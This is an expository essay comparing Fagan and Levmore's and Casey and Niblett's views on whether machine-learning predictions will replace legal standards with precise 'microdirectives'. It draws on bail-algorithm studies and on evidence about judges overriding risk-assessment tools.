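# Fagan and Levmore on AI, Rules and Standards, and the Debate over Microdirectives

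## Rules, standards and Casey and Niblett's microdirectives

Frank Fagan and Saul Levmore's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion* (2019) examines how far machine learning should change the form of laws. The *Southern California Law Review* published it in November 2019, when Fagan taught law at EDHEC Business School in France and Levmore at the University of Chicago. Fagan and Levmore argue that artificial intelligence will let lawmakers replace vague standards with precise rules, as is commonly expected, only where prediction is reliable. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett had gone well beyond the common expectation in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, forecasting that machines would make both forms of law obsolete. Their article was a working paper in November 2015 and appeared in the *Indiana Law Journal* in 2017. Casey was Levmore's colleague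 at Chicago, and Niblett taught at the University of Toronto. Both articles address how much of the law's content a prediction can supply.

### What rules and standards cost

Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before anyone acts. With a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, for example, the driver can read the limit off a sign, and a court has little to decide beyond how fast the car was going. Courts give a standard its content afterwards, case by case. If the law says only "drive reasonably", the driver has to guess what that means on a wet road at dusk, and a judge decides after a crash or a ticket. Both examples come from a 2019 essay by Casey and Niblett, *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*.

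Casey and Niblett note that legal scholars disagree widely about what "rule" and "standard" mean. In a public lecture at Chicago in February 2017, Casey argued that the distinction lacks any coherent, unifying principle, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary. Still, economists of law often distinguish the two by timing, and Casey and Niblett mostly use that definition.

To write a good rule, lawmakers have to work out in advance which facts matter, including in situations that may never come up, and then tell everybody what the rule is. This takes a lot of work, so they stop early and the rule comes out crude. A 55 mph speed limit forbids a careful driver from doing 60 on an empty road at noon, and it permits 55 in fog. Lawyers call these faults over- and under-inclusiveness. They are hard to avoid because a rule, as Coglianese points out in *Moving Toward Personalized Law*,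 is a generalization, and it helps officials by sparing them from looking at each case.

A standard takes little work to write. The judge knows in hindsight which facts mattered and deals only with situations that arose. But each decision costs money, and until a judge decides, people do not know what the law requires of them. Judges also make mistakes. Casey and Niblett mention inconsistency, hindsight bias and judges' private views about what a law is for. They also worry that a government that decides what the law meant after the act can use that freedom to punish people it dislikes. Which form costs less depends on the subject. In *Self-Driving Contracts*, Casey and Niblett (2017) apply the same analysis to private agreements and say that rules do better when outcomes vary little. Drafters also have to compare the effort of gathering information and negotiating beforehand with the effort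 of gathering information and going to court afterwards.

### From a goal to a command

Machine-learning programs find patterns in large sets of past data and use them to predict new cases. They can find patterns that a person would not have thought to look for. For example, Robinson (2017), in *A Normative Evaluation of Algorithmic Law*, mentions the finding that shoppers who buy felt pads for their furniture legs tend to be good credit risks.

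Casey and Niblett would use such predictions to produce a new form of law, the microdirective (originally spelled "micro-directive"). The legislature first enacts a goal without the detail. In Robinson's account of their traffic example, the goal might be to keep road deaths below a certain number. At this stage the law looks like a standard, because it doesn't specify how fast to drive.

A machine then fills in the details that the legislature left out. It uses data on past driving to predict which speeds will serve the goal for different drivers and conditions, and it can do this for every combination that the data cover. Robinson gives a deliberately simple example with four inputs: the hour of the day, three grades of weather, five types of road and three grades of driving record. These produce 24 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 1,080 situations, each with its own speed limit, and no legislature would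 draft them all. Robinson says this is no different in form from having five limits for five types of road, although at some point the tailoring becomes so fine that the character of the law changes.

The machine selects the entry from this catalogue that fits the circumstances. For a driver with a poor record on a rural road in heavy rain at eleven at night, the entry might be 38 miles per hour. This instruction is as definite as a road sign, but it changes with the circumstances, so the limit goes up when the rain stops. The model that produces the limits also changes over time, so permitted speeds can rise without a new statute as cars become safer.

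The scheme depends on delivery as much as on prediction. Nobody could drive while consulting 1,080 speed limits, and a real system would hold far more. The machine therefore stores the limits and shows the driver only the one that applies, on the dashboard, in time to act on it. Casey and Niblett's model for this is the traffic light. They describe a yield sign as a standard and a stop sign as a "clunky rule". A smart traffic light uses data about the junction to reduce a long list of contingent instructions to red or green, and they count it as an early microdirective already in use. They explain in *Self-Driving Contracts* that enforcement also requires a device to record both the conditions and what the person did.

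If all of this works, the driver gets a clear instruction beforehand, which is the attraction of a rule, and the instruction fits the circumstances about as closely as a judge's later verdict would have. The legislature does not have to draft a thousand provisions, and courts do not have to work out what was reasonable one crash at a time. Casey and Niblett therefore say that microdirectives have the benefits of both rules and standards without the costs of either, and that the trade-off between the two will disappear. *Self-Driving Contracts* compares the arrangement to a set of sealed envelopes, each to be opened in one precise state of the world. Because the answers are set before the events happen, nobody can rewrite them afterwards to favour one side.

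The argument depends on the claim that costs will fall. That claim is persuasive for the labour of thinking up contingencies and writing them down. Casey and Niblett based it partly on computing power, which would grow more than a trillionfold by the end of the century if the trend of the previous fifty years continued. But processing power does not supply facts that are missing from the data, which is Fagan and Levmore's objection. It also does not enable a machine to identify what a law is for, a difficulty Casey and Niblett themselves discussed in the 2019 essay.

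### Setting the objective and sending the message

The essay treats the microdirective as the extreme case of "personalized law", meaning law that fits the individual's situation. Casey and Niblett ask of any such project how lawmakers set the law's objective and how the law's content reaches the people who have to obey it.

Speed limits show why specifying a law's objective is a problem. A legislature can set a limit of 55 miles per hour without saying whether it wants fewer accidents, less pollution or quicker journeys, and it may not have decided. An algorithm needs a stated objective, and if its only instruction is to minimize accidents, it will set every limit at zero. The lawmaker therefore has to give specific weights to travel time, accident risk, pollution, fuel and any other relevant factors before the program starts. Identifying errors also requires an objective, because Casey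 and Niblett define an error as an application of the law that does not achieve the law's objective. Without a stated objective, nobody can say whether 38 miles per hour was the wrong limit for a particular driver in the rain.

Casey and Niblett think lawmakers can meet this demand in the case of bail. In most American jurisdictions, a judge deciding on bail weighs the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime against the burdens of jail, and one can try to measure those risks. Casey and Niblett rely on a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which drew mainly on New York data and found that machine predictions of risk could allow lower rates of both detention and crime, with smaller racial disparities. Sentencing is different because retribution and deterrence justify different sentences and require different data, and at present each judge can supply a view of the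 purpose after the fact. Casey and Niblett concede that conventional lawmaking may endure where there is no agreement on purpose, though they add that one might question the legitimacy of a law whose purpose nobody can identify.

Sending the message sooner is usually better, since most drivers want to obey a light that prevents accidents. But taxpayers who know exactly where the line runs can arrange their affairs to defeat the spirit of the law. For fields like tax, Casey and Niblett suggest that the government commit to the content in advance but reveal it only after the taxpayer has acted, an idea they credit to a 1999 article by Levmore. They admit that this leaves the taxpayer uncertain. Uncertainty is the drawback of standards that microdirectives were supposed to remove, so where evasion is the main concern, microdirectives do not deliver the benefits of both rules and standards without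 drawbacks.

### What becomes of judges

In the 2017 article, the law adapts to new situations "without further legislative or judicial action", so in the pure version no judge decides afterward whether someone drove reasonably. The 2019 essay makes the more guarded claim that algorithms could assist judges or "perhaps even replace" them. A machine might give the judge information, suggest a decision, or issue the directive itself. If it issues the directive, the law has to specify when a human may override it.

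Casey and Niblett think people should rarely override an algorithm's output. A human can correct obvious errors, such as the absurd labels that image-recognition programs sometimes give pictures. But other outputs only look wrong because the algorithm has found a counterintuitive connection, and an official who corrects those loses what the algorithm added. Casey and Niblett would keep intervention to a minimum where the purpose is to bind the government in advance or avoid human bias. Critics object that machines, unlike judges, do not give reasons. Casey and Niblett answer that the human brain is more of a black box than any algorithm, and that a written opinion may be a justification composed after the decision. They want the human side of the process to be open to inspection: the objective, the choice of data, the programming and the audited results.

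Lawmakers who cannot agree on an objective may still be fairly content with how courts have decided an issue, such as whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. A machine can then learn to predict how past judges would have ruled, and its predictions can serve as the law. The gain is consistency, since judges were already tailoring the law to each case. Casey and Niblett acknowledge that this could be awkward. If the machine finds that 60 percent of judges would hold a defendant liable, ordering full liability would change the litigants' odds and so their incentive to settle, while awarding 60 percent of the damages would be a dramatic shift in legal doctrine. The method also copies any bias the judges shared, and it is poorly suited to laws whose purpose shifts over time and to fields with little litigation. With few or no new decisions to learn from, the machine could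 not keep the law up to date.

### The limits they concede

The bail study suggests that as algorithms replace judges, it becomes harder to tell who was jailed unnecessarily. Researchers can see when a judge released the wrong person, because that person flees or commits a crime, though even this record is imperfect, since it reflects where the police choose to look. They cannot see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues worked around this by using the differences in leniency between judges. If one algorithm replaces all the judges, those differences disappear, along with the evidence they provide. Casey and Niblett suggest that the system may need some artificial randomization in order to keep learning. In a footnote about a different kind of variation, they also expect citizens to be squeamish about arbitrary differences that are deliberate and automated.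 People would surely find it hard to accept such differences if they helped decide who goes to jail.

Casey and Niblett's 2017 article raises an objection about stability, which Robinson quotes. Every change in the law makes winners and losers, and frequent changes may discourage people from investing in projects that depend on the law. Casey and Niblett reply that a smart machine will take those effects into account. This reply understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the machine can measure what people would have built if the law had not changed, which nobody ever observes.

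People may also object to the monitoring that microdirectives require. A personal speed limit, for example, requires the state to know who is driving, where, and with what record. In *Self-Driving Contracts* Casey and Niblett acknowledge "well-grounded skepticism" about attempts to legislate through microdirectives. They expect private contracts to use them first, because people who accept an insurer's tracking device in exchange for a discount are warier of constant monitoring by the government. The essay adds that a private firm that writes the software may favour its allies, or hide how the program works to keep out competitors.

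Casey and Niblett do not think any of these will finally hold personalized law back. They close the essay by predicting that the obstacle will be "the inability of humans to agree on what law is designed to ...", rather than the technology or a lack of data. In the University of Chicago Law School's *AI and the Law* (2024), Casey still said that such programs need an objective and that it is unclear whether we know what we want from the law in some areas. He is probably right. But Casey and Niblett's confidence about data is odd, because they explain in the same essay how a bail algorithm could wipe out the evidence of its own mistakes.

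## Fagan and Levmore's argument: when prediction fails, standards return

Casey and Niblett expect the data to be good enough once people agree on what a law is for. Fagan and Levmore are less sure. Their objection concerns what a machine can learn from past cases, so it would hold even if everyone agreed on the purpose of bail or a speed limit.

Fagan and Levmore argue that where measurement is difficult, lawmakers should trust AI less and use standards. They begin by reporting that AI promises lawmakers "greater specificity and fewer errors", and that people therefore expect law to move from standards towards rules, so quoting only the opening can make them look like enthusiasts.

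Standards are preferable when prediction is poor, because a detailed rule commits lawmakers to a forecast. If a model wrongly predicts that 50 miles per hour is safe on a certain kind of road, every driver there gets the wrong limit until somebody notices the error. A judge who applies a standard such as "drive reasonably" may also be wrong, but the mistake at first affects only one case.

A precise rule can be replaced by a broad rule as well as by a standard. In a 2021 summary of their position, Fagan and Levmore said that when conditions change fast, judges and machines together applying "standards or broad rules" do better than machines alone applying narrow rules. They said the same of law that covers places where the patterns differ. On this view, a single limit of 55 miles per hour could be better than a table of 1,080 limits, since it relies on fewer predictions. They also expect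 lawmakers to overrule AI where measurement is hard, much as judges now overrule outdated precedents.

### When the future differs from the past

Fagan (2022), in *The Un-Modeled World*, explains the most general cause of failure with two conditions for machine learning, which he takes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The machine must be able to detect a pattern, and the pattern must repeat in a sufficiently similar context. The game of Go meets both conditions because its rules are fixed. Fagan says that if the champion Ke Jie could change the rules so that players captured pieces only at the edges of the board, Ke would easily beat the program AlphaGo until it could retrain.

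Something similar happens in law when new variables appear. A state may start putting ankle bracelets on released prisoners, or its police may get better, and either change can affect who reoffends. Records from before the change describe conditions that no longer exist, so collecting more of them does not help. Programmers cannot solve this by listing every possible future variable in advance. As Fagan points out, a program needs an input before it can compute an output, and there are no records of something that nobody has yet invented.

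This matters less when the machine can retrain quickly. If new evidence arrives within weeks, the machine soon recovers its advantage. But reoffending over three years takes three years to measure, so a model of it is always at least that far out of date. The argument is therefore more persuasive for long prison sentences than for speed limits.

Judges learn from the past too, and a judge with twenty years' experience may be just as out of date as a machine. The argument therefore works only if people cope better than machines with what is new. Fagan and Levmore supported this premise in 2021 by saying that judges, unlike the machine learning of the time, can reason about causes. A judge who understands what an ankle bracelet does can use that understanding to guess its effect before anyone has data on it. The guess may be poor, but a program trained only on older cases has no basis for making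 one.

### Patterns that are only chance

A machine can also go wrong when nothing has changed, by fitting its model to chance patterns in the data. Fagan and Levmore illustrated this fault, called overfitting, with dice. Someone wants a program to predict whether a throw of two fair dice is more likely than not to come up twelve. She records thousands of throws, along with the colour and weight of the dice, the time, the temperature of the room and whether she crossed her fingers. The right answer is always no, since the chance is one in 36. But suppose five throws happened to come up twelve when she threw an orange pair weighing 7.2 grams at 3:15 in the afternoon, in a 64-degree room, with her fingers crossed. The program may then learn to predict a twelve under those conditions.

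Finely tuned rules are especially vulnerable to this because the more situations a law distinguishes, the fewer past cases there are for each. If lawmakers added a few more inputs to the table of 1,080 speed limits, many entries would be based on a handful of crashes or none, and the crashes from one bad week could determine a limit for years.

The standard check for overfitting is to build the model on part of the data and test it on the rest, where a chance pattern will usually fail. This leaves less data for building the model, and legal data are often scarce. Fagan and Levmore noted that 2,379 of the prisoners released in Wisconsin in 2011 reoffended within three years, and that only 111 of these had served more than five years. They thought such numbers too small for convincing work, especially once the analyst adds other variables.

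The check also works only if the future resembles the held-back data. Fagan and Levmore's example is a program that learns from share prices in 2010–2013 and is tested on prices from 2014–2015. Even if it beats talented human competitors in the test, it rarely does much better than they do in 2016–2017. The market has changed by then, partly because other investors have studied the same data.

### Missing variables and reversed patterns

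Sometimes the data leave out a factor that affects the outcome. Fagan and Levmore imagined an ageing prisoner with a severe knee injury. A program may classify him as likely to reoffend because of his criminal record, since its data do not include injuries. A judge who sees him limp into court can conclude without a statistical model that he is less dangerous than his record suggests.

Omitting a variable like this one causes an error about one man, but if the variable is unevenly spread across large groups, omitting it can reverse a pattern in the data. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, one of the "reversal paradoxes" that Fagan and Levmore introduce to lawyers. The invented figures below illustrate it with the number of released defendants in two counties who missed their court dates.

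| | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| County A | 5 of 100 (5%) | 64 of 800 (8%) |
| County B | 240 of 800 (30%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| Both counties | 245 of 900 (27%) | 99 of 900 (11%) |

In each county, defendants with jobs are more likely to come to court than defendants without. In the pooled figures they appear much less likely to, because most of them live in County B, where all defendants miss court more often, perhaps because the courthouse is hard to reach. A program given data on employment but not on county will treat a job as a sign that a defendant will miss court, when it mostly indicates where the defendant lives.

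Suppose the state uses the pooled data to adopt a bail rule that jails anyone whose group has a predicted risk above 20 percent. If the same 1,800 defendants came before the courts again, the rule would jail all 900 with jobs and release all 900 without. It would jail the 100 employed defendants in County A, who are the safest in the table at 5 percent, and release the 100 unemployed defendants in County B, who are the riskiest at 35 percent. The 900 released defendants would miss 99 court dates.

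If the data included the county, the same 20 percent threshold would release everyone in County A and jail everyone in County B. This would jail 900 people, as the pooled rule does, but the released defendants would miss only 69 court dates, fewer than under the pooled rule. The pooled rule also gives defendants a reason not to take a job.

The pooled estimate of 27 percent is right for someone who knows only that a defendant has a job, provided that the mix of cases from the two counties stays the same. But it is badly wrong when a judge in County A uses it for a local defendant. That judge might well notice that defendants with jobs nearly always turn up, and would have good grounds for departing from the rule.

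A programmer could solve this particular problem by adding the county to the data. Machine learning handles many variables at once, and a good program would quickly find the difference. The paradox is serious only when nobody has recorded the variable that separates the groups, or when nobody knows which variable it is.

Statewide bail tools could plausibly have this problem. In *The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment*, Solow-Niederman and colleagues identify Simpson's paradox as a potential consequence of California's Money Bail Reform Act of 2017. They describe a tension between imposing a uniform idea of accuracy and fairness from the top down and fitting the tool to local conditions.

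### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Court decisions create another gap in the data, as Casey and Niblett noticed with jailed defendants. Fagan and Levmore add that this gap can hide a judge's bias. If judges fear very tall defendants and keep them in jail, a program cannot learn that tall people are harmless, even from more records of the same kind.

In the 2019 article, Fagan and Levmore note that this problem extends well beyond prisons. The law often gives a right to one party and so denies it to another, and nobody sees what would have happened if the other party had received it. If a court awards a disputed machine to one of two buyers, it never learns what the other would have produced with it. If a court blocks a merger, no one can measure how the merged company would have performed. A program trained on completed mergers would have data only on those the law had allowed.

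Fagan and Levmore apply their argument to bail and sentencing and to familiar rules of corporate and contract law. A machine could do much better in some of these areas than in others. A bail decision depends largely on one prediction, courts make many such decisions, and the result for a released defendant is known within months. A judge who imposes a six-year sentence waits much longer for the result and never sees what the prisoner would have done if released after three. In business disputes, it may be unclear what result to measure. By Fagan and Levmore's criteria, bail should therefore be one of the better subjects for precise rules, and it also has the best-known evidence.

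### The New York bail study

That evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2018. Casey and Niblett relied on this paper. Kleinberg and his co-authors used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program to predict what each defendant would do if released, based on what judges could see in the file, such as the current charge and prior record. They then tested it on cases they had held back.

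For the New York data, they use "crime" as shorthand for failing to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. The headline reductions in crime are therefore reductions in missed court dates, although they found similar reductions in other offences, including violent ones.

Judges often released people whom the program rated as very risky. In the riskiest 1 percent, the predicted risk of missing court was 62.6 percent, yet judges released almost half. Of those released, 56.3 percent missed court. The judges may have known the risk and accepted it, so these figures do not prove that they misjudged it. To find out, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working that day, so the two groups saw similar defendants. A strict judge who ranked defendants correctly would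 jail the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge released.

The strict judges instead jailed extra people from all levels of predicted risk. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the others raised the jailing rate by 13 percentage points and reduced crime by 18.7 percent. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by raising the rate only 6.3 points. This comparison is the most convincing part of the study because it concerns only defendants whom lenient judges released, so their behaviour is on record and does not have to be guessed.

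The headline figures depend on a guess about what jailed defendants would have done if released. To simulate a policy in which the program ranked everyone, the researchers had to treat some of these defendants as released. They gave each of them the outcomes of released defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Under that assumption, the program could reduce crime by 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by 41.9 percent with no increase in crime.

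The assumption fails if judges noticed something that wasn't in the file, such as a defendant arriving drunk or with family ready to vouch for him. The researchers repeated the analysis with fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden information and got qualitatively similar results. They also trained a second program to predict the judges' own decisions, and released defendants in order of their predicted likelihood of release. This produced much better results than the judges' actual decisions. Whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, whether mood or a defendant's appearance, seems on average to have misled them. This finding counts against the argument that judges should have more discretion because they can observe things the program has no data on.

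### Should anyone expect AI to do better than judges?

Fagan and Levmore suggest that people should not expect AI to outperform humans in law, "where huge data sets are rare". The New York bail study is a clear counterexample, at least in simulation. Fagan and Levmore cited that study in 2021, when they wrote that it is unsurprising when machine learning with large data sets beats an individual judge at prediction.

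Fagan and Levmore also cited a textbook rule of thumb that a deep-learning program needs about 5,000 labelled examples per category for acceptable results, and at least ten million to match or exceed people. They could think of no legal data set that large. But the New York study had fewer than a million cases and used decision trees, a different method, so the ten-million figure is a poor guide to when a court should expect a machine to outperform people.

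Other evidence is mixed, though it mostly favours algorithms. Dressel and Farid had found that laypeople predicted reoffending as accurately as a statistical algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly identical results under similar conditions, but algorithms did better in three other data sets. Their lead was particularly large when participants did not get immediate feedback on their predictions. Judges rarely get immediate feedback either, so this condition is probably closer to a courtroom than the original experiment was.

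People also have little to go on when data is scarce, so scarcity alone is not a reason to prefer them. Fagan and Levmore answer that people bring a theory to the few facts they have. Someone who has had one bad meal at one restaurant and one excellent meal at another will sensibly book a birthday dinner at the second, even though a statistician would call the evidence insignificant. This is a fair point about choices where experience supplies a good theory, but it is less convincing for bail, where the New York results suggest that judges' theories of who is dangerous are often wrong.

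Fagan and Levmore had other reservations about the bail study. Nobody gave the judges a table showing how similar defendants had behaved in the past, which might have improved their decisions. Ranking past defendants accurately also does not guarantee accuracy when conditions change. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training the program on one period and evaluating it on a later one, but all their New York cases came from one city over six years. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites the New York results on whether simple rules do better than judges' discretion, and adds that accuracy may not be a judicial system's most important goal.

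The claim is therefore too broad for bail, though it remains plausible for legal questions with few cases and no agreed measure of success. It also predates the wide use of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of general text. A shortage of past cases on a particular question therefore probably limits them less than it limited the programs of 2019. Fagan (2024), in *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law*, expects such models to take over routine legal work and leave lawyers mainly with value judgments, such as whether to reverse a precedent.

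## Where the two accounts agree and differ on prediction and discretion

Casey and Niblett judge the form of a law as Fagan and Levmore do, by what it costs to write and apply and how often it gives the wrong answer. Both pairs therefore expect precise commands where a machine predicts well. They would probably accept a detailed table of speed limits for a busy motorway with years of sensor records.

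Both accounts would also leave judges some discretion in criminal sentencing, but for different reasons. Casey and Niblett doubt that people will agree on what punishment is for, while Fagan and Levmore doubt that the data can show what a different sentence would have achieved. The accounts differ most clearly when people agree on a law's purpose but predictions are poor. Suppose a new kind of electric scooter appears on city streets. Everyone wants fewer injuries, but nobody knows how the scooters behave on wet cobbles. Under Casey and Niblett's approach, the legislature would state the goal and a machine would issue speed limits, improving them as records came in. Under Fagan and Levmore's approach, the law would require people to "ride reasonably", or set one cautious limit for everyone, until there was enough evidence for more specific limits.

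### Can updating keep up?

Casey and Niblett expect better technology to keep making prediction easier and more accurate. Fagan and Levmore think prediction becomes limited again whenever people do something new. Sometimes the law itself causes the new behaviour. If a machine lowers the speed limit on one road when it rains, some drivers will move to a side street, and the old crash records for that street do not cover the extra traffic.

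The best reply Casey and Niblett could make is that a machine can update its directives continually. Their proposal for self-driving contracts has the machine set each term using information gathered after the parties sign. Similarly, a program that is wrong about scooters in March could be right by June. A legislature might take years to amend an outdated limit, and a court can revise a precedent only when somebody brings a suitable case. A fair assessment would compare the machine with legislatures and courts, which are also often late.

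This is a strong reply where results arrive quickly and in large numbers. But updating needs data on the new situation, and some law has to apply while the data accumulate. If the scooters crash once in every 10,000 trips, and the machine needs 100 crashes to work out which conditions are dangerous, it will need about a million trips. A large city might record that many in a few weeks, but a small town might need years. Until then the machine has to base its limits on data from other vehicles, such as bicycles or mopeds, and a rider who sees "11 mph" on the display can't tell that the limit is a guess.

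Judges have no scooter data at first either, but under a standard they can wait for an actual crash before deciding, which leaves riders unsure of the law until then. Fagan and Levmore's argument therefore supports using standards during a period of transition. It supports keeping them permanently only in fields where new behaviour keeps appearing faster than data about it can be collected.

Updating an algorithm also requires its existing inputs to remain available. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a bail algorithm that officials in a large mid-Atlantic city had updated several times to match recent defendants. In early 2020 the pandemic ended in-person interviews with defendants, and the city temporarily stopped using the algorithm.

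### Judgment about the goal and judgment in the case

Casey and Niblett would mostly confine human judgment to setting up and auditing the system. Fagan and Levmore give people a larger role afterwards, but their comparison with overruled precedents blurs the difference between two kinds of intervention. A court that overrules a precedent changes the law for a whole class of cases, while a bail judge who releases one defendant against a machine's advice changes only that case. Fagan and Levmore's arguments support both kinds, including intervention in individual cases, since the injured prisoner in their example gets a fairer result only if a judge notices his limp.

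Casey and Niblett's warning about undoing the machine's counterintuitive findings mainly concerns individual cases. The law should leave officials discretion if they can usually tell such a finding from a mistake; otherwise, Casey and Niblett are right to restrict it. Researchers can measure how often officials get this right, at least for bail.

In Casey and Niblett's account, a standard survives only as the goal given to the machine, while in Fagan and Levmore's it can still bind citizens directly. For example, a rider who speeds up to avoid a falling branch can argue under a standard that she acted reasonably, but under a microdirective that argument helps her only if the system anticipated falling branches or the law lets a human override the limit.

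### Prediction as a reason to keep standards

John McGinnis and Steven Wasick took a third position before either of these articles appeared. In *Law's Algorithm* (2015), they argue that computation makes standards more attractive. If a program can search past decisions and predict how a court will apply a standard, the standard loses much of its uncertainty but can still adapt to new facts.

In *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, published in Law & Liberty, McGinnis gives the example of Montana, which once replaced its numerical speed limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. The requirement led to a great deal of litigation, and the Montana Supreme Court struck it down because it did not give drivers enough notice of their obligations. McGinnis suggests that an app in the car could now give drivers that notice by predicting what speed the law would treat as reasonable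 given the road, the weather and the time of day.

To the driver, McGinnis and Wasick's forecast would look just like Casey and Niblett's microdirective, since both appear as a number on the dashboard. But the microdirective is the law, while the forecast is a prediction of what the law will turn out to require. A driver who follows a wrong forecast may still lose in court, unless the legislature protects people who rely on the app.

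McGinnis and Wasick favor standards more as prediction improves, which is nearly the opposite of Fagan and Levmore's reason for keeping them, which grows stronger as prediction gets worse. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the predictions can concern different things. An app for drivers in Montana has to predict how courts will rule, while a program that sets safe speeds has to predict crashes. If courts consistently held a mistaken belief about night driving, a program could predict their decisions very well and still be a poor guide to safety.

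Still, McGinnis and Wasick's proposal needs past decisions to learn from, and there are none about the first scooter. If the proposal succeeded, and drivers followed the app and stopped going to court, judges would also produce fewer new decisions. Casey and Niblett saw the same difficulty in copying past judges. Law & Liberty describes a limit at which legal search is free and completely effective, so that law can be both flexible and instantly discoverable, but search alone cannot reach that limit on a question that no court has answered.

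### When an override helps

Fagan and Levmore also claim that a human and an AI together can do better than AI alone. When there are only two possible decisions, an override corrects an error if the machine was wrong and creates one if it was right, so overrides reduce errors only if the machine was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Suppose a machine gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, and judges override 100 of the 1,000 decisions. If 60 of the overrides are right, they remove 60 errors and add 40, so the total falls to 180. If only 20 are right, they remove 20 errors and add 80, so the total rises to 260.

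That test is hard to meet when the machine is good. This one is wrong in 20 percent of cases, so a judge who picked 100 cases at random would expect to find about 20 errors and end up with the bad result of 260. To do better, she has to recognise the unusual cases in which the machine is probably wrong. If the machine were wrong 40 percent of the time, she would only need to choose somewhat better than at random. The arithmetic therefore supports Fagan and Levmore's view that discretion is worth more where prediction is poor, provided that her own judgment does not worsen by as much.

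The threshold of one half also assumes that all errors are equally bad. Suppose that jailing a harmless person is twice as bad as releasing someone who goes on to offend. Releasing a defendant whom the machine would jail is then worthwhile if the machine is wrong in more than a third of such cases. Judges and programmers may weigh these errors differently, so a judge may override the machine because she disagrees about the goal, not because she makes a different prediction.

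### Judges who override bail algorithms

Angelova and her co-authors designed their study to separate those two possibilities. They used 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. The judges were free to disagree, and they rejected 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, or 18 percent overall.

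Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because counting each harmless detained defendant as an error by the algorithm would favour any judge who released more people. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared the misconduct of her 80 with that of the 80 whom the algorithm scored as safest. A judge who was more lenient than the algorithm but ranked defendants in the same order would do exactly as well as the algorithm.

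Judges would have jailed some of the algorithm's 80, so there would be no record of how those defendants behaved on release. The researchers filled this gap by using the differences between judges, as in the New York study. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges and extended the line to the point where a judge would release all such defendants. Other ways of making this estimate gave similar results.

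On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent relative to the mean. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others and similar politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar in the recorded data. Their better results seem to come from how they used information that the algorithm did not have. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had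 been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, weaker judges attached far more importance to race, while better judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

In the New York bail study, a program that imitated the judges did better than the judges themselves. Angelova and colleagues built a similar program and found that the weaker judges also did worse than the program imitating them, while the better judges did better. So information outside the algorithm can be useful, but most judges in the second study seem to have used it badly.

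For routine bail decisions, these results favour Casey and Niblett's presumption against overrides. They do not refute Fagan and Levmore, who claim only that a combination *can* be superior, as it was for a tenth of the judges. However, a court would struggle to reserve the power to override for the good judges, because the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them reliably.

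Conditions in the city also favoured the algorithm. Officials had built the tool from local data, and the study ends when the pandemic begins, so it offers little evidence about how judges cope with sudden change. It was also a weak test of a judge's ability to notice something in person, such as a limp, because judges there usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing itself typically lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link.

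Judges may also follow or reject advice for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40 percent in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. Releasing someone who later offends is presumably easier to defend if the algorithm recommended it.

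### Evidence from other courts

The wider evidence is less favourable to algorithms than the results from this one city. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk assessment in bail, sentencing and parole, and concluded that algorithmic advice has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They give particular weight to the first randomized trial in a real court, which had a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used scoring tool, followed them 70 percent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without the tool.

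One possible reason is that the tool was not good enough to help. A later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which the review also covers, found that the tool alone had a higher error rate than the judges alone and recommended cash bail too often. Advice from a tool that predicts worse than the judge is unlikely to improve her decisions. The presumption against overrides therefore has to depend on how a given tool compares with the judges who use it.

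The tools in use are also simpler than the ones Casey and Niblett or Fagan and Levmore had in mind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most rely on older statistical methods, and they could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use for predicting crime risk, at Pennsylvania's parole board. This may matter less for bail than it seems, because in the mid-Atlantic city the simple scores predicted misconduct nearly as well as the kind of program Kleinberg and colleagues had used in New York.

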